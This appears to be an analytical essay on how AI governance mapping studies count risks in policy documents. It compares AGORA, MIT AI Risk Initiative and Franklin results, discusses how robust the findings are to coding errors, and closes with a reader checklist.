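The Emerging Technology Observatory used AGORA's hand codes to describe the 147 enacted documents. Most of them order studies, support AI projects with grants or training, require evaluations, bring people together or call for further plans and policies. Few set performance requirements, start pilot projects or create new institutions.

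Incentives for compliance, such as fines, were so rare that the Observatory left them out of its analysis. This fits Franklin's finding that few policies are backed by enforcement, and the agreement is useful because the two measurements used different documents, coders and rules. But most of the 147 documents are sections of defense acts, which usually give orders to the government, and Congress has little reason to fine the Defense Department. The rarity of fines in these documents is therefore weak evidence about how often laws for companies include them.

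After security, the most common risk codes were reliability and safety. The Observatory also found that about twice as many documents address risks as address harms. In AGORA, a risk is a characteristic of an AI system, such as bias or poor reliability, and a harm is a consequence in the world, such as an injury. The ratio therefore depends on how the codebook distinguishes the two.

The Observatory suggests that Congress may focus more on harnessing AI than on addressing its downsides, because fewer documents mention risks or harms than contain strategies such as government support. This comparison is weak because AGORA's strategy codes describe what a document does, and almost every operative provision does something. For example, a section that orders a review of defenses against AI-enabled biological attacks contains both a strategy and a risk. Even if every document in the collection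 were about danger, strategies would still be at least as common as risks. Counting how many of the studies and grants in these documents are about risks would be more informative.

The hand codes also partly support the model's codes. AGORA's annotators found security most often and reliability second. In the federal study, the model assigned AI system security most often and, leaving out the disputed code for governance failure, lack of robustness second. This agreement suggests that the model identifies the most common risks about as people would. The two results aren't separate evidence about lawmakers, because the 684 federal documents probably include most of the 147.

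### Why alignment ranks first in one map and 17th in another

Franklin scored alignment and control highest of the eight groups. In the federal study, only 38 of 684 documents mention AI pursuing its own goals, the MIT taxonomy's code for misaligned AI. That code ties for 17th of 24 risks. Most of the apparent conflict between the two results probably comes from differences in the categories and the choice of documents.

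Franklin's category is much broader. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* explains that alignment risks score high because they match what AI companies already do, and gives safety evaluations, disclosure requirements and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) as examples of available tools. In the MIT taxonomy, provisions about these activities would often fall under dangerous capabilities, lack of robustness or lack of transparency, which are all in the same broad domain as misaligned goals. Between 261 (38%) and 594 (87%) of the federal documents mention some risk in that domain, depending on how many mention more than one.

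The two maps mostly agree on narrower risks. Franklin lists "deceptive alignment monitoring" among 11 risks with almost no coverage in any of the 21 documents. This monitoring means checking whether an AI system only appears to share its developers' goals, which is close to the MIT code. Both maps therefore suggest that policy documents rarely address misaligned goals specifically.

The results also depend on which documents are included. Franklin selected documents partly for their relevance to the most advanced AI. Without the policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the average for alignment and control would fall from 1.04 to about 0.91, and its lead over the governance group would shrink from 0.19 to 0.09. The federal collection, by contrast, includes many narrow defense provisions. The Emerging Technology Observatory quotes one from the 2024 defense act that orders a pilot program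 on the logistics of aerial refueling. We wouldn't expect a provision like that to mention an AI system's goals.

Differences between the scoring rules explain very little of the low rank of misaligned goals. If we score each federal document 0 for no mention of a risk, 1 for minimal coverage and 2 for good coverage, and rank the risks by average score, misaligned goals come 18th.

Coding errors are also unlikely to explain the federal result. The model coded 38 documents as covering misaligned goals, compared with 184 for loss of privacy, which ranked fifth. Even if all 38 codes were right, the model would have had to miss about four in every five relevant documents for the true count to reach 184. The MIT team reports that the model tends to err the other way, assigning coverage too readily. Errors could matter more in the matrix, where alignment would lose first place if a stricter scorer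 lowered each document's score for that group by 0.2 points and left the other groups' scores unchanged.

Having the MIT model rate Franklin's 21 documents could test these explanations. The main cause would be the breadth of Franklin's category if the model still rarely found coverage of misaligned goals, and the choice of documents if it found such coverage often.

### Which claims survive coding errors

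Nobody has published error rates for each of the MIT map's codes, but readers can work out how large the errors would have to be to overturn a claim.

Large gaps between common and rare risks are the safest findings. In the federal study, the model labeled 332 documents as mentioning AI system security and nine as mentioning multi-agent risks. If it found 90% of the documents on security but wrongly flagged a quarter of the others, the corrected count for security would be about 248. If it also missed half of the documents on multi-agent risks and never flagged one wrongly, the true count for those risks would be 18. Security would still be almost 14 times as common. For the true count for security to be 18 as well, the model would have to have wrongly flagged about 47% of the documents that don't mention security.

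The least-covered risks also stayed the same after the method changed. In the 2025 pilot, CSET listed AI welfare, multi-agent risks and the devaluation of human effort as the least covered. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists the same three first on its current page, although the team had since changed the scale and the prompts. This consistency is encouraging, but the model could have missed the same documents both times.

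Close rankings are much less secure. Lack of robustness appears in 261 documents and competitive dynamics in 251, so 11 wrong codes, equivalent to less than 2% of the collection, would be enough to reverse their order. Changing the depth floor also made health care and national security swap places near the top of the sector ranking that includes depth.

Near-zero counts support the claim that policy documents rarely cover a risk, but not much more. One federal document covers power centralization well and two cover environmental harm well, but counts this small don't show that environmental harm gets twice as much serious attention.

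Trends between versions of a map are also unreliable. Lack of transparency was third in the pilot and is now listed fifth. The drop may reflect waning interest among lawmakers, the growth of the collection, the new scale and prompts introduced in the April 2026 update with CSET, or some combination of these. Separating these causes would require recoding the old documents with the new method. The MIT AI Risk Initiative advises readers to treat the scores as "indicative of broad patterns rather than precise measurements".

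Even perfect coding could not show that a risk is under-governed, because that also requires a standard for how much governance is enough and evidence about what existing law does. Hung and colleagues point out that finance and health care are already heavily regulated, so a low count of AI documents is possible whether there is too little law or plenty.

Hung and colleagues state this limit clearly but don't always keep to it. They write that some sectors don't receive regulatory attention "commensurate with their rated vulnerability", as if the rating determined how much attention a sector should get. Franklin similarly concludes that governance follows institutional capability rather than the size of a risk, although the matrix doesn't measure the size of any risk.

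In their expert survey, Saeri and colleagues report an expected severity of 3.47 out of 5 for power centralization over the next five years, almost the same as the 3.49 for dangerous capabilities. Yet 21 federal documents mention power centralization, while 123 mention dangerous capabilities. This gap is a good reason to examine power centralization more closely, but it doesn't show that more AI laws would reduce the risk. Competition law may already cover part of it, and Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the experts which measures would work.

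### A checklist for readers

1. **What counts as addressing a risk?** If the count includes brief mentions, read "addressed" as "mentioned".
2. **Which documents are missing?** Look for general laws, state laws and company policies before accepting that a subject is neglected.
3. **How many documents are behind each percentage?** Treat differences of a few documents as ties.
4. **How often is the coder wrong about this particular risk?** If nobody has measured it, work out how many errors would overturn the claim.
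5. **Do two maps define the category in the same way?** Compare the definitions, not the names.
6. **Do the numbers fit together?** Check that averages are possible given the individual scores, and recalculate one value of any combined score by hand.
7. **Would another reasonable scale change the ranking?** This is most likely when a score combines different kinds of measurement.
8. **Did the method change between two dates?** A new model, prompt, scale or set of documents can produce a trend.
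9. **What supports the word "gap"?** A low count needs separate evidence that existing rules are inadequate.
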